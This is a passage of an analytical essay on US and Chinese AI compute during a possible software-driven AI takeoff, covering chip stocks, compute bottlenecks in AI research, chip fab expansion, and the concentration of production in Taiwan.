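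China's position is less secure. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total is abroad, where the owners or the host governments could cut off access in days. That would leave China with about 1.8 million H100e. Foreign governments could not easily recover the chips already in China, though Nvidia does not service smuggled ones. Many of the smuggled chips arrived in lots of a few dozen or a few hundred, so using them together on one large job might require moving and reinstalling them. China's data centers also seem to be smaller. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

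Some chips are close to China but not yet in use. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports. An H200 is rated for the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Beijing could approve the shipments overnight, but installation would take weeks to months.

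The size of the US lead over China therefore depends on whether the chips Chinese companies use abroad are counted as China's. At the end of 2025, about 14 million H100e were in the United States. That is five times China's compute if Chinese companies keep access to chips abroad, and eight times if they lose it. The lower ratio is the better one to use if trade continues during a takeoff, and the higher one if the takeoff begins with a crisis between the two governments.

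## Work out what a fixed stock of chips can do

A software-driven takeoff uses chips mainly to run AI workers and experiments. The workers are copies of a trained model that write code, analyze results and plan experiments. In AI research, an experiment usually means training a model to see whether an idea works. Both uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a developer that runs more workers has less compute left to test their ideas.

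Until recently, experiments took nearly all research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. AI workers now use a larger share than before. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though from a very low base.

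### From chips to AI workers

Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. If a typical task would take a person one working day, then:

AI workers = H100e × tokens per second per H100e × 86,400 seconds × success rate ÷ tokens per task

A side with a million H100e could attempt about 350,000 day-long tasks a day if each chip generates 200 tokens a second and each task takes 50 million tokens. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human help 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At that success rate, the chips would do the work of about 120,000 people.

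The two token figures here are round numbers that only illustrate the method. Real figures can easily differ tenfold between models and tasks, and developers rarely publish them for their best models. An estimate can use prices instead, because a customer's bill reflects how many tokens the work took.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures for the company's own research in August. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. The average was therefore at least $940 a day per researcher, or $38 per agent-hour. It could have been three times that, since the heaviest users may have used far more than $7,000.

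The calculation also needs the hourly cost of a chip. Epoch AI cites press reports that put OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at $16 billion. OpenAI's compute grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e that year, so it paid about $2 per H100e per hour. If compute makes up between a quarter and all of the list price, one working agent occupies roughly 5 to 55 H100e. A million H100e could then run roughly 20,000 to 200,000 agents around the clock.

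An hour of an agent's time is also worth more or less than an hour of a person's, depending on the task. In the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention. Any calculation that depends on the absolute number of AI workers therefore needs to use the whole tenfold range. A comparison between two sides is much more reliable, because most of these errors cancel out if both run similar models.

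### How large a software lead makes up for fewer chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of copies a developer can run as:

copies = software efficiency × compute for running models ÷ compute per copy at the starting efficiency

A method that halves the compute needed to run a model doubles the number of copies that the whole stock of chips can run, including the old chips. A developer can load a new model onto its chips in days, while doubling the world's stock of chips takes seven to nine months at recent growth rates.

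The formula covers only efficiency. A software lead can also bring new abilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these separately, as a shrinking share of research tasks that only humans can do.

Suppose one side has 1 million H100e and its rival has 7 million, a ratio between the fivefold and eightfold estimates of the US lead over China. If the smaller side's software is four times as efficient as its rival's, it can run 57% as many AI workers. To run the same number, it needs software seven times as efficient.

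The number of months of lead this takes depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham et al. cite estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for training as a whole.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Lead needed to offset a sevenfold chip gap | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 21 months | 1.4 times |
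| 3.5-fold a year | 19 months | 1.5 times |
| 10-fold a year | 10 months | 2.2 times |
| Doubling every month (hypothetical takeoff) | 3 months | 16 times |

The AI Futures Project observes that all the big AI companies in the United States and China are within about a year of one another. Companies hire away each other's researchers, and anyone can learn a lot by using a rival's model or reading the papers about it. A one-year lead would offset a sevenfold gap only at the fastest of the three estimated rates. If efficiency doubled every month during a takeoff, a three-month lead would be enough.

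The lead also has to last. If the smaller side loses its advantage partway through, it must have been further ahead before then to do as much total work as its rival:

required efficiency advantage = 1 + 6 × (length of takeoff ÷ length of lead)

A lead must be sevenfold if it lasts the whole takeoff, 13-fold if it lasts half of it, and 25-fold if it lasts a quarter. This calculation treats early and late work as equally valuable. Early work would be worth more if AI workers could use it to improve their own software quickly, but how quickly they could do so depends on how many experiments they need.

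### Does AI research run short of compute?

Skeptics of a takeoff driven by software alone point out that AI researchers learn mostly by experiment. With a fixed number of chips, a million brilliant AI workers might spend most of their time waiting for results. Others reply that better researchers would pick better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop failing ones early.

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

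speed of progress = [*a* × compute^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × labor^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Compute and labor are measured as multiples of their current levels, so the speed starts at 1. The weight *a* reflects the importance of compute relative to labor, and the exponent *ρ* (rho) reflects how easily one can replace the other. When *ρ* is negative, the two are complements, and a shortage of either limits the speed. If *ρ* is zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, compute^*a* × labor^(1 − *a*).

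If compute and labor have equal weights, compute stays fixed and labor grows 1,000-fold, an exponent of −1 gives a speed of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. The 0.5 comes from compute, so no amount of labor can reduce it.

| Exponent *ρ* | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Maximum speed with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (strong complements) | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
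| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 32 times | No limit |

The AI Futures Project estimates that a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times faster. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labor produces that speedup if the exponent is about −0.04, which is close to Cobb-Douglas. But the AI workers in this estimate are much better than the average researcher, so effective labor grows more than a thousandfold and the implied bottleneck is tighter.

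The weights matter as much as the exponent, and equal weights are only a convention. If a developer spends its money efficiently, labor's weight in the Cobb-Douglas case equals its share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 70%, based on research spending across the whole economy, so a thousandfold increase in labor makes progress 126 times faster. AI companies spend a much larger share on compute. Cunningham et al. cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that weight, the same increase in labor would make progress only 10 times faster.

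### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labor replaces compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. If a company buys much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably easy to substitute. The elasticity of substitution measures the strength of that response and equals 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*). Labor and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

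Their baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so that each experiment takes more compute as models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With equal weights on compute and labor, a thousandfold increase in labor would make progress about 330 times faster under the baseline estimate, but no faster at an elasticity of zero.

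The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had a research compute figure only for OpenAI in 2024, when research compute was a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this assumption could make the lower estimate badly wrong. Both later wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Cunningham, and that paper calls the findings inconclusive.

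In Whitfill and Wu's model, whether an intelligence explosion can happen with fixed compute depends heavily on the elasticity. If it is below 1, software progress can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If it is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as the gains from extra research outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

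### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably won't stop a software explosion until late in the process. He was answering Epoch AI, which took an exponent of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing. With equal weights, that exponent would cap progress at about six times its current speed.

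Davidson objects that such studies cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital only roughly doubles, whereas a takeoff could multiply AI labor by many thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. A limit of six times seems implausibly low to him, given how much unlimited talent could improve experiments and the code that runs them.

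His most important argument is that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software would then increase both inputs.

A skeptic can answer that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which doesn't increase. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument but not a decisive one, because AI companies also hired many more researchers over that decade, which could have hidden the effect of a shortage. Cunningham et al. cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small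 scale. If so, small experiments may miss some of the most valuable improvements.

Davidson's best guess is an exponent between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software could raise effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. In a separate analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year.

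Davidson says the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference early in an explosion, but it can still matter for estimating the value of chips. With 1,000 times the labor, −0.2 gives a tenfold speedup and 0 gives a 32-fold speedup. If those speeds held constant, work that took four months in the faster case would take a year in the slower one, long enough for new chips to more than double the stock.

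### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

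Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labor it would take to double the pace of capabilities progress. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if software alone caused the doubling, it must have improved two to three times as fast as before. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labor and compute, that takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

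That match is weak support for Cobb-Douglas. Twelve times the labor gives a speed of 3.5 at an exponent of 0, 3.0 at −0.2 and 1.8 at −1. Cotra's range for software is two to three, which is some evidence against a very tight bottleneck but not enough to distinguish a mild one from none. Self-reports and the amount of code people write also tend to be unreliable measures of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

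EconoTimes reports that in OpenAI's November follow-up to *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models. If a project needs every kind of task, the tasks agents do badly will take up more and more of the human researchers' time.

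*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's report as finding no bottlenecks so far. But nobody has yet tested this with a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic was reportedly set to double its spending on compute between the first and second quarters of 2026. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, while the company's compute was also growing. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

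An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. In the training workloads OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models expanded to use about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently already had other uses for it, though those uses may have been less valuable.

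Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its AI progress, and it attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's position may be changing, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published in November that using AI to help build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

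Cunningham et al. tried to calculate whether AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They estimate that this would require each one-point rise in an index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%. The effect seems to be growing, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon. For now, their result suggests that sustained acceleration needs more chips.

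### Research speed with one seventh of the chips

The side with one seventh of the chips and software seven times as efficient can run as many AI workers as its rival. If its software also cuts the compute needed for useful experiments by a factor of seven, as Davidson's argument implies, the two sides advance at the same speed.

If progress instead depends on experiments near the size of the largest models, the smaller side can run only one seventh as many. With equal weights, its research would move at 38% of its rival's speed at an exponent of 0, 34% at −0.2 and 25% at −1. To keep up by adding workers alone, it would need software 49 times as efficient as its rival's at an exponent of 0 and about 180 times as efficient at −0.2, while at −1 no number of workers would be enough.

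The smaller side's slower progress would gradually erase its lead. If the rival's algorithms improved tenfold a year and the smaller side's improved at 25–38% of that speed, a sevenfold advantage would disappear in 14 to 16 months, even if no secrets leaked. That advantage could decide the outcome of a six-month takeoff, but it would be gone before the middle of a three-year one.

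## Estimate how fast chip fabs can add to the stock

In a takeoff that lasts more than about a year, most of the computing power at the end comes from chips that did not exist at the start. Their production has four stages: logic wafers, HBM, advanced packaging and servers. The tightest stage sets the total:

chips per year = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip), (packaging capacity ÷ packaging per chip) and (chips that server makers can install)

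Suppose a year's logic dies are enough for 10 million chips, the HBM for 8 million and the packaging for 9 million. The industry can make 8 million chips. If memory companies raise their output by 25%, chip production rises by only 12.5%, because packaging limits it to 9 million. An estimate based on a single stage can therefore go wrong once suppliers respond to the shortage.

### The shortage of 2026

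By May 2026, CNAS had concluded that chip production was replacing electricity as the tightest limit on new AI compute. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 but have run near or above 100% since late that year, partly because the company has delayed maintenance. Going from 70% to 100% produces 43% more wafers without a new fab, but a chipmaker can do that only once.

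Memory is scarce for a different reason. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, so making more HBM greatly reduces the supply of DRAM. AI already accounts for most demand for DRAM, and the amount of memory that fits on a wafer has barely increased in a decade. CNAS quotes the chief executive of SK Hynix as saying the shortage could last until 2030.

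Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%. Doubling the price of logic dies would therefore raise the cost of an AI chip's components by only about 14%, which helps explain why AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for wafers.

In May, CNAS cited SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, which described TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity as "tight but easing." But in July, Wei told investors that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He welcomed Intel's competing technology, because TSMC still sells the wafer when Intel does the packaging.

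Packaging plants are easier to add than fabs. TSMC expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. One of TSMC's packaging sites is a converted display factory that may process more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Constraint in 2026 | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
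| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC | 3-nanometer lines full, 2-nanometer capacity booked through 2028 | 2–4 years for a new fab, less for converting older lines |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Clean-room space and competition with ordinary DRAM | Years for a new fab |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel as an alternative | Packaging and test equipment | Probably 1–2 years, less in an existing building |
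| Servers | Foxconn and other contract manufacturers | Central processors (CPUs) and DRAM | Months for assembly, longer for the chips |

The last stage partly depends on the first. AI agents that browse the web or run programs need many CPUs, and TSMC makes most of these CPUs on the same leading-edge lines as AI chips. Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance the two kinds of chip.

The supply outlook has since worsened. CNAS reports that in April Wei expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to the Korean-language news article *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). The company is spending $60–64 billion on expansion in 2026, up from the $52–56 billion it planned in January. 张 reports that TSMC has nearly 25 projects under way, although the plants listed add up to fewer than 20.

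Nobody knows how far demand exceeds supply. In November 2025, Wei put demand at about three times what TSMC could produce, according to CNAS. An analyst on the July call assumed that demand for the newest processes exceeded supply by 30–50%, and Wei would say only that the gap was very big. Customers also tend to order more than they need during a shortage. Wei joked that his customers' individually truthful statements don't add up to the truth. Orders are therefore best read as an upper limit on demand.

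### Three sources of growth

Total growth in AI compute is easier to project after splitting it into three factors:

growth in AI compute = growth in leading-edge wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in computing power per wafer

The figure to use for the first factor is the 25% annual growth, from 2022 to 2027, in TSMC's combined capacity at 3 and 5 nanometers, the processes behind most recent AI chips. TSMC publishes other growth rates that are easy to use by mistake. It expects sales to grow 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its total capacity, which includes old processes, has historically grown by only mid to high single digits a year, 박 reports.

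Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC also expects its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise elevenfold between 2022 and 2026, or 82% a year. If leading-edge wafers grew by 25% a year, AI's share of them must have grown by about 46% a year (1.82 ÷ 1.25 = 1.46).

The rest of the growth in compute comes from more computing power per wafer. Epoch AI's estimate that compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 implies that computing power per wafer grew 1.81-fold a year. Its more recent estimate of 2.5-fold growth implies 1.37-fold, if the number of AI wafers kept growing at the same pace. The lower figure is close to Forethought's estimate that computation per dollar doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year.

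Any error in the first two factors ends up in the third. For example, some AI chips in 2022 came from 7-nanometer lines, which the capacity figure omits, so part of the apparent growth in AI's share was a move to newer processes.

Computing power per chip can also rise without any increase in computing power per wafer. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom doubled TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 with only about 65% more chips, because the average chip was about 21% more powerful. But a chip that is twice as powerful because it contains twice as much silicon provides no more computing power per wafer.

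### Taking wafers from phones

AI's share of output on the most important process cannot keep growing for long. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The share would therefore grow by about 43% in 2027, but by at most another 16% in 2028, because that would bring it to 100%.

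The table below extends the split on that basis. It keeps wafer growth at 25% and computing power per wafer at its recent rate.

| Period | Leading-edge wafers | AI's share | Computing power per wafer | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2022 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.81 | 3.3 |
| Since 2024 | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.37 | 2.5 |
| 2027 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.37 | 2.4 |
| 2028 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.37 | 2.0 |
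| Later years | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.7 |

Three years on this path would multiply yearly output about eightfold. At the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would grow almost sixteenfold.

Phones are the largest remaining source of wafers for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers now used for phones could instead yield 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips, or about 3.5 million H100e. If that refers to a year of production, it would add about 12% to the roughly 30 million H100e that the industry is likely to deliver in 2026. Switching all the 3-nanometer phone wafers to AI chips would add 46%, about as much as output grows in five months at the recent rate.

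The first extra chips could be ready within four to six months because the fabs and machines already exist, so phone wafers are one of the few sources of new chips that could matter in a takeoff of less than a year. But the extra logic dies would be useless without more HBM and packaging, and Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers already used more than 90% of both in 2025.

The same designers used only about 12% of advanced logic that year, so AI has more room to expand if it can also use older processes. At 46% growth a year, going from 12% to 100% would take more than five years. But an older process gets less computing power out of each wafer, and designers have to rework a chip before a fab can make it on another process. Some of the remaining wafers also go into CPUs and networking chips that AI data centers need.

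The new 2-nanometer lines are the best reason to expect a milder slowdown. According to 张, TSMC told investors in October that its 2-nanometer capacity would more than double in 2027. The 2-nanometer process then brought in 8% of wafer revenue, and 3 and 5 nanometers together brought in 61%. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, doubling 2-nanometer capacity and adding 25% to the other two would raise leading-edge capacity by about 34%. If AI's share stayed constant, compute would then grow 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. Sustaining 2.5-fold growth would require 82% more leading-edge wafers every year.

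### Why a new fab takes years

Much of the delay comes before construction starts, because chipmakers fear overbuilding. During the pandemic, car and electronics companies canceled orders and then could not get chips when demand returned. According to CNAS, many of them ordered twice to be safe, and chipmakers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle capacity and large losses. Repeated booms and busts have shrunk the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom, TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, which limits how many chips exist today.

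Once a company decides to build, it first needs a clean room, because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. CNAS considers these rooms a main reason that logic and memory output cannot respond quickly to demand.

ASML needs four to five months to assemble an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which weighs about 180 tons, and seven to nine months including installation in the fab. Customers typically order 12 to 18 months ahead. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but by October it described the supply of tools as tight. An analyst on the July call noted that ASML had just announced a capacity expansion for 2028.

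After a fab's machines are installed, engineers still have to raise its yield, the share of dies that work. A small change in one production step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, so they process wafers, find the defects, adjust the settings and repeat until the yield is high enough. Since a wafer takes roughly three months to finish, a team that waits for complete results can go through this cycle only about four times a year. The team can test many settings at once and inspect unfinished wafers, but some defects appear only at the end or in mass production.

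TSMC is learning faster by starting 2-nanometer production at five fab units in the first year, which gives engineers more data from each cycle. Tom's Hardware reports that transferring the process between sites was 20% faster than it was for 3 nanometers.

All of this applies to building another fab for a process that already works. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. In a three-year takeoff, fabs could therefore use only processes that were already well along in development when the takeoff began.

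### What money and emergency powers could shorten

A government could remove most of the delay caused by fear of overbuilding if it promised to buy a new fab's output, or paid for empty fab shells that companies equip when demand arrives. Large customers could do the same by paying in advance. Chipmakers might need no persuading in a takeoff that everyone could see, but guarantees are most useful before a takeoff begins because fabs take so long to build.

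Emergency powers could also speed up construction. Building a fab takes roughly 18 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. The difference comes from permits, rules, labor and the experience of local builders rather than physical limits, and a determined government could quickly change at least the permits and rules.

The supply of lithography machines is harder to increase. A company that pays more can move ahead in ASML's queue, but another company then waits longer, and the world's total stays the same until ASML and its suppliers expand. Paying more would still be worth it for a country that cared about its own share.

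Fabs can partly choose how long a wafer spends in production. Wafers usually move through some steps in batches of 25, and at machines that process one wafer at a time, they wait for the rest of the batch. Atsuyoshi Koike, who leads the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, argues that processing wafers one at a time throughout would finish each one much sooner but use the machines less efficiently. A government expecting a six-month takeoff might accept fewer chips to get them earlier, but over three years the lost output would outweigh the benefit of getting the first chips sooner.

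Converting existing lines is probably the best use of emergency money. The 3-nanometer process shares 85–90% of its tools with the 5-nanometer process, and TSMC is already converting some of its older lines. Conversion gets more computing power out of each wafer, but it doesn't increase the total number of wafers.

### Would advanced AI speed this up?

An engineer who builds AI systems for a chip fab has made a skeptical estimate of the effect if AI suddenly became able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed. Without such AI, the engineer expects the world's chip capacity to grow 7% a year, and capacity at 7 nanometers and below to grow 14%. With it, the growth rates would be 20–30% higher over the next two to three years: 8.4–9.1% for all chips and 16.8–18.2% for advanced ones. After three years, that would mean only 8–11% more advanced wafers than without such AI.

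The engineer thinks humanoid robots would hardly change this. Leading fabs already move and process wafers automatically, and people mainly repair and maintain the machines. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could do enormous damage, so fabs would test robots for months before relying on them.

A simple formula shows what such an estimate depends on. If a fraction *f* of the time needed to expand production is digital work, and AI does that work ten times faster, then:

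speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ 10)

A speedup of 20–30% corresponds to *f* between about 19% and 26%. Making the AI even faster would add little, because with *f* at 26%, even instant digital work would give a speedup of only about 35%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the delay is physical, which a fab engineer is well placed to judge. But the engineer calls the 20–30% figure a guess and is less sure about what AI will be able to do than about how fabs work.

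One good reason to expect more is that the baseline is not a physical limit. TSMC is adding 3- and 5-nanometer capacity at 25% a year. It planned to add 2-nanometer capacity at 70% a year, and has since raised that plan. It built or converted an average of four fab units a year in the past and nine a year in 2025 and 2026. Strong demand and a larger budget more than doubled the pace, without superhuman engineers. If AI makes chips more valuable, investment alone could raise growth by more than the engineer allows for, at least until machines run short.

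The estimate also counts wafers, but a takeoff depends on computing power. Chip design is mostly digital work, which the assumed AI does well. Computing power per wafer has recently grown 1.37 times a year, compared with the 1.81 times implied for the period since 2022. If AI raised growth to that higher rate, the same wafers would provide 2.3 times as much computing power after three years as they would at the recent rate, a far larger gain than extra wafers would bring.

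Existing fabs could improve too. TSMC already uses AI to schedule machines and decide when to clean them. It says AI-assisted adjustment has cut more than 20% from the time needed to validate new tools and reach mass production. If that stage takes a year, a new fab opens two to three months sooner.

Suppose AI raised the yield of a large die from 70% to 85%, got 10% more wafers through each machine and produced a design with 30% more computing power per unit of area. Together, these gains would raise output by 74%, about as much as it grows in seven months at the recent rate. These numbers are only illustrative. Gains from yield are limited because yield cannot exceed 100%, and a mature process may already be well above 70%.

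Better schedules could raise fab output within weeks, but wafers made with better settings take about three months to finish. A new chip design needs new masks, test chips and qualification, so the chips would probably take a year or more to reach data centers in large numbers. Much higher output per wafer would soon run into the limits on HBM and packaging.

The skeptical estimate is reasonable for new fab capacity in the first two years of a takeoff, but too low for compute over three years. I expect AI to add little to chip output in the first six months, and after that to increase it mainly through better designs and yields. My estimate would be much higher if there were evidence that ASML could triple its output within two years, or that engineers could predict yields by simulation instead of running wafers.

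### Terafab as a test of fast entry

Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are trying to enter chipmaking. Their Terafab project would put logic, memory, packaging and testing on one site, which they believe will shorten the production cycle. The first phase would cost $16.8 billion and use Intel's forthcoming 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. The chips would go into robots, driverless cars and data centers in space.

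The two companies project that they will need more than a terawatt of compute a year, but they don't say when. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centers in 2025, a terawatt would power about 900 million H100e. That is around 30 times what the whole industry is likely to add in 2026.

The money committed so far to Terafab's first phase would pay for about one leading-edge fab, which costs roughly $10–25 billion. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) describes a possible expansion to $119 billion, about two years of TSMC's current capital spending.

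Construction began in April 2026 at Tesla's campus in Austin, and Tesla and SpaceX plan a production site in Grimes County, Texas, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026). Alex gives 2027 as the target for test chips. Meeting it would show that the companies can build and equip a small line quickly, but test chips are weak evidence of yield in mass production. In July, when an analyst asked about competitors, Wei said that choosing a process, testing designs on it and raising output takes about five years. Five years from the start of construction would be 2031.

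Terafab's choice of partners supports Wei's view that money cannot replace experience. Terafab plans to use a process that Intel developed, and TSMC said in October that it was discussing whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity. 张 reports that the talks were at an early stage and that Wei was open to different arrangements, but that he insisted TSMC would have to operate any such fab. If the two sides agree, Terafab could become a useful source of chips, but it would be evidence that an outsider's money and construction crews can help an experienced chipmaker expand faster, not that a newcomer can make chips.

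An estimate for a takeoff that ends before 2028 should leave Terafab out. For a later takeoff, deliveries of lithography machines to Texas would indicate future output better than the size of the site, because a fab cannot make leading-edge chips without these machines and customers order them more than a year ahead.

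## Allow for the concentration of fabs in Taiwan

The projections of fab output so far assume that TSMC's plants keep running. Most of those plants are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and which has frequent earthquakes. If Taiwan stopped shipping chips, both sides would have to rely largely on the chips they already had.

### How much of the supply comes from Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones are made in Taiwan. The common claim that Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips usually relies on a figure for TSMC as a company, as in Invezz's *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (2026).

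Most of the gap between 90% and 62% probably comes from a broader definition of "most advanced" that includes Samsung's and Intel's fabs. TSMC's plants abroad explain little of it, because the lower figure measures capacity in 2024 and the company's first Arizona fab began volume production only late that year.

Taiwan's share of AI chip production outside China is close to 100%, higher than either percentage, because Samsung and Intel make few AI chips and TSMC will make 3-nanometer chips only in Taiwan until its second Arizona fab opens. Huawei is the main exception, with about 3% of the computing power the industry is likely to deliver in 2026.

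Advanced packaging is at least as concentrated in Taiwan as fabrication. 赵颖's *量产与动工同月落地* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, lists TSMC packaging plants at six sites across Taiwan, while the company's Arizona packaging plant is still in early construction. According to Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026), the Chiayi county site, one of those six, is becoming one of the largest advanced packaging bases in the world.

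The stage of production with the least capacity limits total output, so if production in Taiwan halted, wafers made elsewhere would be useful only to the extent that there was packaging capacity outside Taiwan for them. If Arizona made 10% of all AI wafers but only 2% of packaging capacity was outside Taiwan, at most 2% of output would continue. An estimate that counted only wafers would be at least five times too high.

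### How soon Arizona could replace Taiwan

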